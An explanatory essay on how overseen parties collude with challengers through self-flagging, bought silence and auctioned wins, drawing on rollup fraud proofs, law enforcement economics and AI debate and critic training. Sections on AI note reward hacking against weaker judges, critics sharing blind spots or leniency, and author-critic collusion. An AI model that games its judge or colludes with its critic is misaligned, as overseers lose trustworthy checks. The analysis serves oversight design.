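# Paying the Challenger out of the Penalty: Collusion between the Overseen and the Overseer

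## What does it mean to pay the challenger out of the penalty?

Many oversight systems pay whoever reports a fault, often with money taken from the party at fault. Suppose a firm deposits 100 as a guarantee that a statement it has published is true. Anyone may check the statement, and if somebody proves it false, the whole deposit goes to that person. The rule is meant to deter lying and reward checking, but the firm may secretly own the account that supplies the proof, in which case it pays the 100 to itself.

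Blockchains use rules very similar to this one. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. This makes computing on it expensive, so developers do most of the work on cheaper systems and post only the results to the ledger. In one popular design, the optimistic rollup, a *proposer* locks up a deposit and posts a result, which the system accepts unless someone challenges it in time. In *Hollow Victory*, Lee (2025) describes how a dishonest proposer can respond after an honest checker files a valid challenge. The proposer files a rival challenge from a second account, wins with it, and collects the reward. The proposer then loses only the part of the deposit that the rules withhold from the winner, which Lee reports is small in most rollups.

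The same roles have different names in law, software and AI, so this section defines common terms. The *overseen party* is the person, firm or AI whose work others check, and it loses the *penalty*, P, if they rightly flag a fault. The *challenger* is whoever reports the fault and may earn something for doing so; an AI in this role is a *critic*. The *reward share*, r (α in Lee's notation), is the fraction of the penalty that goes to the challenger. The rest, (1 − r)P, may go to a treasury or to victims, or it may be destroyed, which blockchain developers call *burning*. The overseen party keeps its *gain*, g, from a violation only if nobody flags it. In the example above, P is 100 and r is 1.

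An overseen party can cheat such a rule by *self-flagging*, which means reporting its own violation through a challenger it controls and collecting the reward. It then recovers money after being penalised. It can also use *bought silence*, which means giving a real challenger money or favours to say nothing. It then avoids the penalty and keeps g as well. An *independent challenger* shares no owner, goals or side payments with the overseen party.

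### Why not just pay overseers a wage?

Checking takes effort, and an overseer on a flat wage earns the same with or without it. The economic analysis goes back to Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the size of the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that later work applied the same reasoning to enforcers and proposed rewards large enough to make collusion with offenders unprofitable.

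Their own model has an AI *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to send an answer for closer inspection. Say the auditor earns b for catching a bad answer, loses f for a false alarm over a good one, and spends c every time it looks. If a fraction q of the answers are good, a look is worth on average

(1 − q)b − qf − c.

On a flat wage b is zero and the expression is negative whatever q is, so an auditor who cares only about pay never looks. With b = 10, f = 2 and c = 1, the auditor gains by looking as long as fewer than 75% of the answers are good. Raising b to 100 moves that threshold to about 97%. Agarwal and colleagues stress that a harsher penalty on the solver makes bad answers rarer, which gives the auditor less to find and less reason to look, so a designer can't simply raise the penalty and leave the auditor's pay alone.

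Blockchain researchers call a version of this the verifier's dilemma. If everyone expects honest results, nobody checks, and cheating becomes safe. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, split a challenger's costs into the cost of finding the fraud and the cost of seeing the challenge through. The challenger must pay the first up front, without knowing whether someone else will win the reward.

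Outsiders also tend to know things that official overseers don't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informants whose tips lead to sanctions. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who explained complicated transactions among many entities, pointed out key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. Salaried investigators would probably have taken longer without this help. The agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that fiscal year. Software firms also pay for outside knowledge. Google paid over $17 million in 2025 to more than 700 researchers who reported flaws, over 40% more than in 2024, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

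Paying for reports brings in bad reports along with good ones. Of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 came from two people. In October 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). To limit bad reports, OpenAI's public bounty for AI safety flaws considers a report that outside text can hijack a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Rollups go further and require a deposit from the challenger as well as the proposer. If the challenge fails, the proposer receives the challenger's deposit.

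### Five schemes and who funds them

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | What happens to the remainder | Is the payer the party at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower awards (SEC) | Violators, through a fund that holds their fines | The informant: 10–30% of the sanctions collected | The government keeps it or returns it to harmed investors | Yes |
| Bug bounties | The firm that runs the software | The outside researcher | There is none, since nobody forfeits anything | The firm answers for the product, but the person who wrote the flaw pays nothing |
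| Red-team payouts | The AI developer | The tester who defeats the safeguards | There is none | As for bug bounties |
| Fraud challenges on blockchains | The proposer, from the deposit | The successful challenger | Usually a common treasury; seldom burned | Yes |
| AI debate | The author, in reward points | The critic | There is none, since the critic gets all that the author loses | Yes |

The SEC's arrangement is slightly less direct than the deposit of 100, because awards come out of a common pool rather than from the money of the firm the informant exposed. But the pool's only outside source of money is violators' sanctions, and the size of each award depends on what the agency collects in that case. The informant who untangled those complicated transactions had received nothing when the SEC issued its order, because the agency had not yet collected anything. The US False Claims Act similarly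 gives a share of the recovery, at most 30%, to private people who successfully sue in the government's name over fraud against it.

Blockchains differ widely in r. On the rollup Optimism, whoever successfully counters a claim receives the deposit behind it. Its competitor Arbitrum sets aside 1% of confiscated deposits for defenders and sends the rest to the treasury of its governing organisation. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives as the reason that attackers can sometimes profit by posting the honest side's deposits as well as their own. Burning the remainder would also keep it from the attacker, though Lee and colleagues note that few protocols do this.

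No penalty funds bug bounties or payouts to red teams, which are groups of testers who try to make a system fail before a real adversary does. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past all of a set of biological-safety safeguards on its models, to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Its rewards for ordinary security flaws now reach $172,000 with bonuses, as reported by Pogorelec (2026). OpenAI pays these sums because it wants to hear about the flaws, and it doesn't take the money from the engineers who introduced them.

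That makes them a case of *outside funding*: someone other than the party at fault pays the reward, so the reward can exceed what that party loses. (If one counts the firm as a single actor, it pays for its own faults, but then it has little reason to send itself the money.) When the reward is a share of the penalty, an overseen party and its secret accomplice pay P and receive at most P, so the best they can do by self-flagging is to get their own money back. Under outside funding, they can profit. An engineer can plant a flaw and have a friend report it for $30,000, and the pair is $30,000 better off if nobody traces the flaw to its source. But outside funding also lets the payer offer a challenger more than the overseen party would pay for silence, which no share of the penalty can do.

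### Rewards, critics and debate in AI

In AI training, penalties and rewards are usually numbers rather than money. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a model by reward, developers have it write several answers to the same question, score each one, and adjust the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a program compares each answer with a known solution. Developers can train a model to check answers in the same way. They show it a question with a candidate answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and reward it when its verdict matches the truth.

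So a "penalty" here is a low score, which makes some behaviour rarer. Agarwal and colleagues likewise use "incentivized" to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. We can use these economic terms without assuming that a model wants points the way a firm wants money.

Often there is no known solution to compare an answer with, so developers have another AI model score it. The scoring model makes mistakes, and the model being trained learns to exploit them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows that as training on mathematics problems goes on, the AI judge's score rises while the share of correct answers falls. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it judges, which is also when people most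 need oversight to work.

One possible remedy is a critic that reads what the author model wrote and points out faults, either to give the judge more information or to help the author revise. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the critic earns a reward only if its feedback identifies a real weakness, the author acts on it, and the revision improves on that point. The author loses no points when the critic succeeds, so the reward resembles outside funding more than a forfeited deposit.

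Debate does take the critic's reward from the author. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point he or she can assess, rather than survey every destination. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

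The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain equals the other side's loss. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, an author writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the author wins. If six votes go to the author, the author scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The scores always add to 1, so the game is strictly constant-sum, but subtracting half a point from each score makes it zero-sum without changing either side's incentives. In the terms of the opening example, debate is a deposit with r = 1, because every point the author loses goes to the critic.

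### Control and resemblance

In that experiment, one model played both the author and the critic. Whether this is like a proposer with two accounts depends on how the roles are connected, and two different kinds of connection are easy to confuse.

One is *control*, where a single party decides what both author and challenger do, or collects what both of them earn. The proposer with a second account is a clear example. The closest equivalent in AI is *shared weights*, where one neural network plays both roles and training either role changes both. Kenton and colleagues use shared weights, as does *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a single model both to write solutions and to check them. Sharing weights still differs from sharing earnings, because in debate training the developers score each role separately and reward the critic for exactly what they penalise in the author,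 whereas the proposer cares only about the combined balance of both accounts.

The other connection is *resemblance*. Author and critic may be copies of one model, or different models that learned from much the same text. A critic may then miss a fault because it would have made the same mistake. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that models asked to check answers one at a time tend to approve their own, even when those are wrong. A more speculative worry is that two similar models might reason their way to the same policy of leniency without communicating. A critic can therefore fit the definition of an independent challenger, sharing no owner or goals with the author and exchanging no side payments, and still be a poor check.

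These problems need different remedies. Lowering r makes self-flagging more expensive for a proposer who controls the challenger, but it does not help a critic that cannot detect the fault. A critic from a different family of models may help with shared blind spots, but a rule that only requires a different challenger will not stop a proposer who can open an account under another name.

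## How can the overseen party escape the penalty by colluding with the challenger?

If nobody challenges a dishonest proposer, it keeps the gain g and loses nothing, so it would be foolish to report itself. But once an independent challenger has found the fraud, or is about to, the proposer will lose both g and P whatever it does, and can influence only who collects the reward.

If an account the proposer controls collects the reward, the proposer pays P, gets back rP, and so loses (1 − r)P. If its accounts collect only a fraction φ of the reward, it loses (1 − φr)P. With the deposit of 100 and r = 1, a proposer that collects the whole reward misses out on the gain it had hoped for but loses no money, while one that collects half the reward misses out on the gain and also loses 50.

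### Racing to report oneself

Lee and colleagues, whose model supplies the formula with φ, likewise argue that challengers who collude with the proposer have no reason to file while no one else does. Once an honest challenger expects to profit from filing, the colluding challengers' best response is to file too.

*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) analysed a system in which private enforcers catch offenders and keep the fines. An offender who learns that an enforcer is about to catch him can turn himself in first, or hire someone to do it, and receive his own fine. In the paper's example, a thief takes property worth $10 and faces a 1% chance of being caught and fined $1,000, so the expected fine equals his gain. But if he can always turn himself in just before capture, he gets the $1,000 back and only has to return the $10, which reduces the expected cost of a theft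 to 10 cents.

We can do a similar calculation for the deposit of 100, with a gain of 30 from undetected fraud. Let p be the chance that an independent challenger finds the fraud. Committing it is worth on average

(1 − p)g − p(1 − φr)P.

Without self-flagging, φ is zero and fraud pays only if p is below about 23%. If the proposer can recapture half of a full reward, fraud pays up to 37.5%. If it can recapture everything, fraud pays at any chance of detection short of certainty. (This assumes that the proposer always gets enough warning to file its own challenge.)

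The maximum φ depends on the rules for choosing winners. When all valid challengers share the reward equally, φ is the fraction of them who collude with the proposer. When one winner gets the whole reward and ties are broken at random, the coalition's average share is the same. When the proposer can decide the order of challenges, its own account always wins and φ is effectively 1.

Lee and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the challengers collude. That seems optimistic when anyone can open another account. If nine sham accounts shared a reward with one honest challenger, φ would rise to 0.9 and the proposer would lose 10 instead of 100. Each account has to put up its own deposit, but that money is mostly tied up rather than spent.

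Self-flagging also takes the reward from the person who did the work. Lee and colleagues prove that if only one challenger can win and the proposer sells the winning place, an honest challenger always loses what it spent finding the fraud. The proposer's accomplice can outbid anyone because its payment stays within the coalition. A larger deposit doesn't help. Having an outsider sell the place doesn't reliably help either, because honest challengers then bid away their profit to the outsider.

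Random selection gives honest challengers a chance, but everyone who checks for fraud pays to do so, and only one of them receives the reward. If finding a fraud costs 3, completing a challenge costs 10 and the reward is 100, challengers lose money on average once more than 30 compete. A challenger who expects to lose money may stop checking altogether. The proposer then keeps the 30 without having to flag itself.

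### Selling the right to win

A proposer can recover most of its deposit even from challengers it has no connection to. In the rollups that Lee models, several people can dispute the same result in parallel, and the reward goes to the one whose dispute finishes first. Since the proposer is the opponent in every dispute, it can deliberately lose one early in exchange for payment from that challenger.

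The sale runs through a contract on the blockchain, so the bidders don't have to trust a known cheat. The proposer deposits a sum equal to the reward as a guarantee. Challengers open disputes of their own and bid for the right to finish first. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the winner's dispute finishes first, the contract passes the payment to the proposer; if not, the winner receives the proposer's guarantee. A challenger who refuses to take part will probably get nothing, so it makes sense to bid nearly the full reward.

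To work out what the proposer loses, Lee adds the extra collateral, D, that each side posts during a dispute. The winner receives R = rP + D. Each of n bidders values winning at some amount between R − μ and R, where μ is a small spread that reflects their different circumstances. If these valuations are independent and spread evenly, the second-highest bid averages R − 2μ/(n + 1). The proposer forfeits P + D and receives that bid, so its expected loss is

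(1 − r)P + 2μ/(n + 1).

With P = 100, r = 1, D = 10, μ = 5 and four bidders, the proposer forfeits 110 and receives 108 on average, for a loss of 2. The winning challenger values the prize at 109 on average and so keeps 1, before the costs of taking part. With nine bidders, the proposer would lose only 1. More competition among challengers therefore makes the fraud cheaper, when a designer would hope for the opposite.

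The model assumes that bidders care only about average profit, that the auction contract works as written, and that the proposer can't win a dispute by stalling until time runs out. Its weakest part is the condition for joining the auction. In Lee's model, a challenger joins whenever μ > c(n + 1), where c is the cost of bidding. This compares the cost with the *winner's* profit, but bidders don't know in advance who will win. Each of n similar bidders has a 1/n chance of winning, so the condition should be μ > cn(n + 1). If μ is 5 and c is 0.2, four bidders will join under the corrected condition, compared with 23 under Lee's.

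The proposer still loses only 2 out of 110, so the conclusion holds. But Lee's limiting case, in which μ shrinks to zero and the loss falls to (1 − r)P, can't happen if bidding costs anything, because nobody would pay to enter an auction that leaves the winner no profit.

Lee proposes holding the reward in escrow until every dispute over a result has ended, then awarding it by a fixed rule based partly on who challenged promptly. Finishing a dispute first would then bring no advantage. However, pending transactions are often visible before they enter the ledger, so an attacker who sees a pending challenge can try to get its own in first. Challengers might have to submit through private channels to prevent this.

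Lee also proposes hiding challenges until it is too late to copy them. Each challenger submits a *commitment*, a coded version of its decision that nobody else can read, and reveals the decision after the deadline for commitments. This requires extra transactions. Submitting a commitment may also signal that something is wrong, so Lee suggests regular tests of attention to make commitments routine.

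The scheme as Lee describes it also seems to have a gap, because it has no penalty for committing a challenge and never revealing it. A dishonest proposer could commit a challenge against its own result every time and reveal it only if somebody else reveals one. It would have to share the reward, but it would no longer need any warning.

### What silence is worth

All of this happens after the overseen party has failed to keep the fault secret. If it reaches the challenger in time, it may be able to pay the challenger to stay silent instead.

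A report costs the overseen party P + g, so it will pay up to that much to prevent one. The challenger gives up a reward of rP by staying silent. Both can gain from a deal whenever rP is less than P + g, or equivalently whenever

r < 1 + g/P.

Take a penalty of P = 100, all of which goes to the challenger (r = 1), and a violation that earns the overseen party a further g = 30 only if nobody reports it. The overseen party will pay up to 130 to prevent a report, and the challenger will accept any bribe above 100. That leaves 30 for them to share, so even a challenger who would receive the entire penalty has a reason to take the bribe.

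If they split the 30 equally, the bribe is 115. The overseen party is then 15 better off than if the challenger had reported it, but still 85 worse off than if it had never broken the rule, so the bribe deters almost as well as the fine would. The harm is that the false statement stands, and people will go on relying on it. An overseer on a flat wage gives up no reward by staying silent, so an even split would make the bribe only 65, leaving the overseen party just 35 worse off than if it had followed the rule.

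Bribes weaken deterrence when they are smaller than the fine. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) illustrates this with a numerical example. Offenders face an 11% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine, so an offence pays only if it brings in more than $1,100. If enforcers accept bribes of $7,000 instead of imposing the fine, the threshold falls to $770. Enforcers can also threaten to frame innocent people, who then face a 3.3% chance of having to pay $7,000 to avoid being framed. Obeying the law therefore gives less protection from having to pay, and the threshold falls further, to $539.

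The state can also punish the bribe. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the authorities sometimes discover a bribe, undo it, and fine both sides. Suppose that in the deposit example they discover 10% of bribes, and the violator then also loses its gain of 30. The fines would have to total at least 270 to make the deal unattractive.

The overseen party may also hesitate to pay a bribe because the challenger could take the money and report anyway, or come back for more. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a restaurant inspector can remove this fear by handing over the evidence of a health violation. That doesn't work on a blockchain, where anyone can recompute the result, but a contract might work if it pays the challenger only after the deadline has passed without a challenge.

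Having several challengers is a more serious obstacle. Landes and Posner note that bribing one enforcer doesn't stop another from bringing the case, although the first may have information that others can't easily get. If k challengers each have proof and could each claim the full reward alone, the violator must pay each of them more than rP, so the deal can work only if krP is less than P + g. In the example, bribing two challengers would cost more than 200, but their silence is worth only 130 to the violator. Rival challengers do much less to prevent self-flagging, since the proposer can still race them for the reward or sell them the right to win it.

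### Paying enforcers enough to refuse

Agarwal and colleagues propose rewarding AI auditors so well that collusion stops paying. The idea comes from Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which considered two ways of rewarding enforcers to this end.

One way to deter bribery is to make the overseer's job too valuable to risk. Becker and Stigler would pay enforcers well and monitor them. In a simplified version, an official who takes a bribe keeps it but has a chance q of losing a job worth W more than the official's best alternative. The official refuses any bribe smaller than qW. If a violator is willing to pay 130 and q is 10%, W must be at least 1,300. This is expensive, but Becker and Stigler suggest that the government could recover the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee. The fee works much like a deposit, which the overseer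 gets back over time in higher wages unless caught taking bribes.

Their other method is to let private enforcers keep the fine. In the full proposal, as Landes and Posner describe it, private firms would investigate and prosecute even criminal cases, keep everything the offender paid, and reimburse the defendant's legal costs if they lost. Becker and Stigler seem to have favoured this approach, since a line quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) calls rewarding success "preferable" to penalising malfeasance.

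An enforcer who keeps the whole fine has r = 1. Whether this prevents bribes depends on whether reporting the offence also takes away the offender's gain. In Polinsky and Shavell's model it doesn't, so the offender would pay at most the fine as a bribe, and the enforcer can get that much by reporting. The model fits a driver who was speeding yesterday, but not a false statement that keeps making money until somebody exposes it. A bribe then protects those future earnings as well as saving the fine, so the offender can offer the enforcer more than the fine even when r = 1.

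Landes and Posner mention another weakness of the proposal in a footnote. It works only if offenders can't turn themselves in and collect the reward, an assumption Becker and Stigler had not stated. Landes and Posner doubt that simply banning this would be enough, since an offender could hire an agent to do it.

Landes and Posner also explain why a government might not want to hand over the whole fine. Lawmakers set high fines partly so that they can spend less on catching people, but a high fine gives a private enforcer who keeps it a reason to spend more, which leads to too much enforcement. Taxing the enforcer would fix this, but it would also reopen a gap between what the offender pays and what the enforcer receives, so the offender and enforcer could settle privately for an amount in between.

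They see such a gap in American class actions, in which one lawyer sues for a large group of people who each lost too little to sue alone. The lawyer receives only a fraction of the damages. Suppose a court would award 100 and give the lawyer 20. The defendant and the lawyer would both be better off with a settlement of 60 that gives the lawyer 30, and this need not look like a bribe. The group would then receive 30 instead of 80.

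### The supervisor who hides evidence

In the bribes above, the violator negotiates after the challenger has found something, when the challenger is in a strong position. Collusion does more damage when the two agree beforehand. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studies an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent, such as an employer, an engineer and a worker. The worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the employer. The employer can't check the count, and the engineer can always report too few faults.

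Without secret payments, the employer can learn everything by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and can base the worker's pay on the report. (Tirole takes the effort of inspection as given, setting aside the problem that an overseer on a fixed wage may not inspect.) With secret payments, the worker can share the benefit of a good report with the engineer, who then hides the faults. The employer learns nothing, whatever it pays the engineer, and might as well not hire one.

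The employer cannot fix this by paying the engineer for each fault reported, because the pair cares about their combined pay. If a reported fault costs the worker 10 and earns the engineer 6, the pair loses 4 by reporting it and will hide it. If the engineer earns 14, the pair gains 4 from each reported fault, so the worker has reason to make more of them. If the engineer earns exactly 10, the pair loses nothing by reporting honestly, but the worker also has no reason to avoid faults.

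Tirole stresses that this example is extreme. If the employer can observe something else that reflects quality, such as customer complaints, it can tie the engineer's pay to that. A supervisor who didn't mind risk could also take over all the profits and losses in return for a fixed payment to the principal, and would then want the worker to do well.

Tirole's evidence that such coalitions exist is mostly observational. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found in studies of a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly that foremen usually sided with their workers and told management little. Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours rather than money. Favours are easier to return in long relationships, which he argues helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants around.

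The overseen party can also pay the challenger before any inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to agents who pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. This can be far cheaper than buying silence later. If a challenger expects to find a violation in 5% of inspections, earns 100 per violation and spends 1 per inspection, each inspection earns it a net 4 on average. A payment of 5 would be enough to prevent the inspection, compared with more than 100 to buy silence once the challenger has proof. The offer may itself suggest a violation, though, since honest parties have less reason to make it.

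### When the reward exceeds the penalty

A designer who wants to rule out bribes can offer the challenger at least P + g, or 130 in the example. The penalty supplies only 100, so the other 30 has to come from outside funding.

But a violator that controls a challenger can break the rule on purpose, report itself, pay the penalty of 100 and collect the reward of 130. It makes 30, as much as it would have made from the same violation if nobody had noticed, and without the risk. In general, a reward large enough to outbid every bribe pays a colluding pair at least g for each violation it stages and reports, minus the cost of staging it.

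So no single reward prevents both problems when the payer can't tell whether the challenger is independent. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar result for enforcers who frame innocent people. In their model, the best reward is usually either low enough to make framing unprofitable, which lets bribery continue, or high enough to stop bribery, which leads enforcers to extort money from the innocent.

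Landes and Posner are less worried about enforcers who manufacture cases, for example by inventing an offence, encouraging someone to commit one, or waiting for an attempted crime to succeed because the fine will be larger. They expect framing to be a poor investment because money spent proving something true in court usually achieves more than money spent proving something false. This argument is reasonable for framing, but it doesn't apply to staged violations, where the offence and the evidence are real. A more accurate court would convict, and therefore pay out, more reliably in such cases.

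### Controlling the only challenger

The proposer in the opening example flagged itself because somebody else was about to. If it controls the only challenger, nobody else will flag it. Staying silent is then worth g, while reporting itself costs (1 − r)P, which is zero at best. In the example, the proposer keeps 30 if it stays silent and ends up with nothing if it reports, even at r = 1, so no value of r from 0 to 1 gives it a reason to report.

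Only an outside reward of more than P + g would change this, and the party could then earn that reward again with another violation. The threshold is the same for bribing an independent challenger, because two parties who can bargain freely will maximise their combined income, as a single owner would. However, the violator has to pay an independent challenger more than 100 to stay silent, and pays nothing if the challenger is its own.

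## Does destroying part of the penalty help?

Burning part of the penalty gives a proposer who controls the only challenger no reason to report its own fraud, since it makes reporting even more expensive. Burning helps when an independent challenger may find the fraud. A proposer who races that challenger, or takes payment to let it win, can recover at most rP, because the burned part is lost to everyone. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) gives this as the reason for burning part of a deposit. It adds that a proposer who refutes its own false claim also delays the system, which is itself an attack.

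But burning also reduces what an honest challenger earns, which makes the challenger cheaper to bribe and less inclined to check claims. The table below shows these effects for a penalty of 100, a gain of 30 and a cost c of 5 to check one claim. It assumes the proposer and the challenger are people or firms with money of their own, not a single AI playing both roles. It also treats self-flagging and bribery separately, and lets a proposer who flags itself collect the whole reward.

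| Reward share, r | Cost of self-flagging, (1 − r)P | Room for a bribe, P + g − rP | Violation rate at which checking pays, c/(rP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 129 | Unattainable |

The room for a bribe is the gap between the most the proposer would pay for silence, 130, and the least the challenger would accept. The last column accounts for challengers paying to check every claim but earning money only from false ones. If a fraction v of claims are false, a check earns v × rP on average, which has to cover its cost, c. With r at 0.01, about the share Arbitrum sets aside for defenders, a successful challenge earns 1, so checking loses money even if every claim is false.

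To rule out bribes, r must be at least 1 + g/P, which is 1.3 here. If the designer also wants self-flagging to cost at least a fraction η of the penalty, even for a proposer who recaptures the whole reward, r must be at most 1 − η. That is always less than 1, so no value of r meets both requirements. The gap is often much wider than in this example. Mamageishvili and Felten consider a rollup that holds $1 billion and requires a $1 million deposit. Someone who could steal everything could outbid any reward smaller than about 1,001 times the deposit.

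### How much to burn

A designer may not need to rule out every bribe, because an expensive bribe also deters. Suppose some proposers can win any race to report themselves but can't contact the challenger, while others can offer a bribe but can't race. The designer doesn't know which kind it will face. Suppose also that challengers accept any bribe larger than the reward they would give up.

A proposer who bribes keeps its gain of 30 and pays rP, while one who flags itself loses (1 − r)P. At r = 1, the racer loses nothing. At r = 0.5, the racer loses 50, but the briber pays 50 and ends up only 20 worse off than if it had never cheated. At r = 0.01, silence costs about 1 and the briber comes out 29 ahead. The share that works best against whichever proposer gets off more lightly makes the two losses equal:

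r = (1 + g/P)/2.

In the example, r is 0.65 and either proposer loses 35. Burning about a third of the penalty therefore helps, though much less than the nominal penalty of 100 suggests. If the briber and the challenger instead split the benefit of their deal equally, the best share falls to about 0.43 and the loss rises to about 57. But if the gain exceeds the penalty and challengers accept the minimum, buying silence is profitable at any share up to 1.

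A proposer who can both race and bribe is harder to deter. A challenger who expects to lose the race earns nothing by reporting, so almost any bribe is worth taking, whatever r is.

### Burning when nobody colludes

The table treats the violation rate as fixed, but that rate depends on how often challengers check. This is the verifier's dilemma again. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* describes it with the line "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

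Mamageishvili and Felten show that both sides must vary what they do. The proposer cheats just often enough for checking to break even, and the challenger checks just often enough for cheating to break even. They give the challenger the whole deposit to keep the analysis simple. If the challenger gets only a share r of the deposit P, the proposer cheats on a fraction c/(rP) of claims and the challenger checks a fraction g/(P + g) of them.

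Burning part of the penalty changes only how often the proposer cheats. In the example, the challenger checks about 23% of claims whether r is 1 or 0.5, because an independent challenger's report costs the proposer the full 100 either way. But burning half the penalty doubles the rate of cheating from 5% to 10%, so false claims that nobody checks rise from 3.8% to 7.7% of all claims. At r = 0.01, nobody checks and the proposer might as well cheat every time.

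One remedy is to make challengers put up a stake, L, which they lose if they fail to challenge a false claim. This works only if someone eventually discovers the false claim. The rate of cheating then falls to c/(rP + L). With r at 0.01 and a stake of 50, the rate is 9.8%, slightly lower than with r at 0.5 and no stake. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, also finds that challengers with little or nothing to lose would rather guess than pay to check.

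Mamageishvili and Felten consider giving the stakes of challengers who missed a fraud, along with the proposer's deposit, to an outsider who catches it. In a footnote, they observe that the proposer could be that outsider by posting a false claim, waiting for everyone to miss it, and then exposing it. If the proposer had deposited 100 and two challengers had staked 50 each, the proposer would get its deposit back and gain another 100. Burning the challengers' stakes would remove that profit and still leave challengers with a reason to check.

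### Larger deposits

Raising the penalty seems an easy way to offset the cost of burning. If P doubles to 200 in the example and the designer resets r by the same formula, the loss facing both the racer and the briber rises from 35 to 85. Checking also becomes profitable at a lower rate of violations. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten's forum summary of their paper, lists a larger proposer deposit among the ways to make it less likely that someone makes a false claim and nobody checks it.

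Their formula supports this only for deposits above √(gL). In their example, $1 billion is at risk and each challenger stakes $100,000, so the turning point is $10 million. Raising the deposit from $1 million to $10 million would make failure about 8% *more* likely, because challengers would check less often, which would more than offset the reduction in cheating. The effect is tiny in absolute terms, since a check costs only $1 and the chance of failure is below one in a billion either way. The cost of capital is probably the more serious objection, because honest proposers also have to lock up the larger deposit and give up what the money could earn elsewhere.

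### Several independent challengers

Burning is much more useful when several independent challengers can each prove the fraud, because the proposer then has to bribe all of them. With k challengers, bribery fails if r is at least (1 + g/P)/k. This is compatible with a cap of 1 − η whenever

k ≥ (1 + g/P)/(1 − η).

In the example, the designer needs three challengers to make self-flagging cost half the penalty and seven to make it cost 80%. The $1 billion rollup with the $1 million deposit would need 2,002 challengers even to make it cost half, and they would have to be separate people, not accounts belonging to a few people.

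More challengers also means less pay for each. If three of them report the same violation and split a reward of 50, each receives about 17, and with a checking cost of 5 they break even only if 30% of claims are false. Mamageishvili and Felten prove that this makes the rate of cheating rise with the number of challengers. In their rollup, going from one challenger to twelve raises the rate from about 0.9 to 5.3 false claims per million, while the chance that somebody checks stays at 99.9%. They therefore recommend as few challengers as possible, with some to spare in case a few go offline. But they assume that everyone is independent and don't consider bribes, which are a good reason to want more challengers.

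### Can one share satisfy honest challengers and still punish the proposer?

Lee and colleagues ask whether destroying part of the penalty helps when A of N challengers secretly work with the proposer. They set two goals. Honest challengers must not lose money on average when a claim is false, and the proposer and its accomplices together must lose at least a fraction η of the deposit.

The goals conflict when only one challenger can win. If the proposer sells the winning place, honest challengers always lose to an accomplice. If a block builder (a specialist who decides the order of transactions) sells it, competition pushes the price up to the reward minus the cost of finishing the challenge. All the bidders have already paid to find the fraud, and even the winner never recovers that cost.

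Picking the winner at random avoids both auctions, but honest challengers then need a reward that grows with N. Deterrence requires r to be at most (1 − η)/φ, where φ is the coalition's share of the challengers, so the two goals are incompatible when the group is large enough.

So Lee and colleagues propose that every valid challenger should win and share the reward equally. If each challenger's total cost is at most c, both goals hold when

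Nc/P ≤ r ≤ min{1, (1 − η)/φ}.

In an example with 50 challengers, 20 of them accomplices, each challenger has a cost of 1, the deposit is 200 and the required loss is 80%. The lower limit on r is 50/200, or 0.25, and the upper limit is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. At r = 0.5, each challenger receives 2, so the accomplices recover 40 and the coalition loses 160, the required 80%. Without burning, the accomplices would recover 80 and the coalition would lose only 60% of the deposit. A designer who doesn't know how many challengers are accomplices, but trusts that they are fewer than half, can keep r at or below 2(1 − η), which is 0.4 here.

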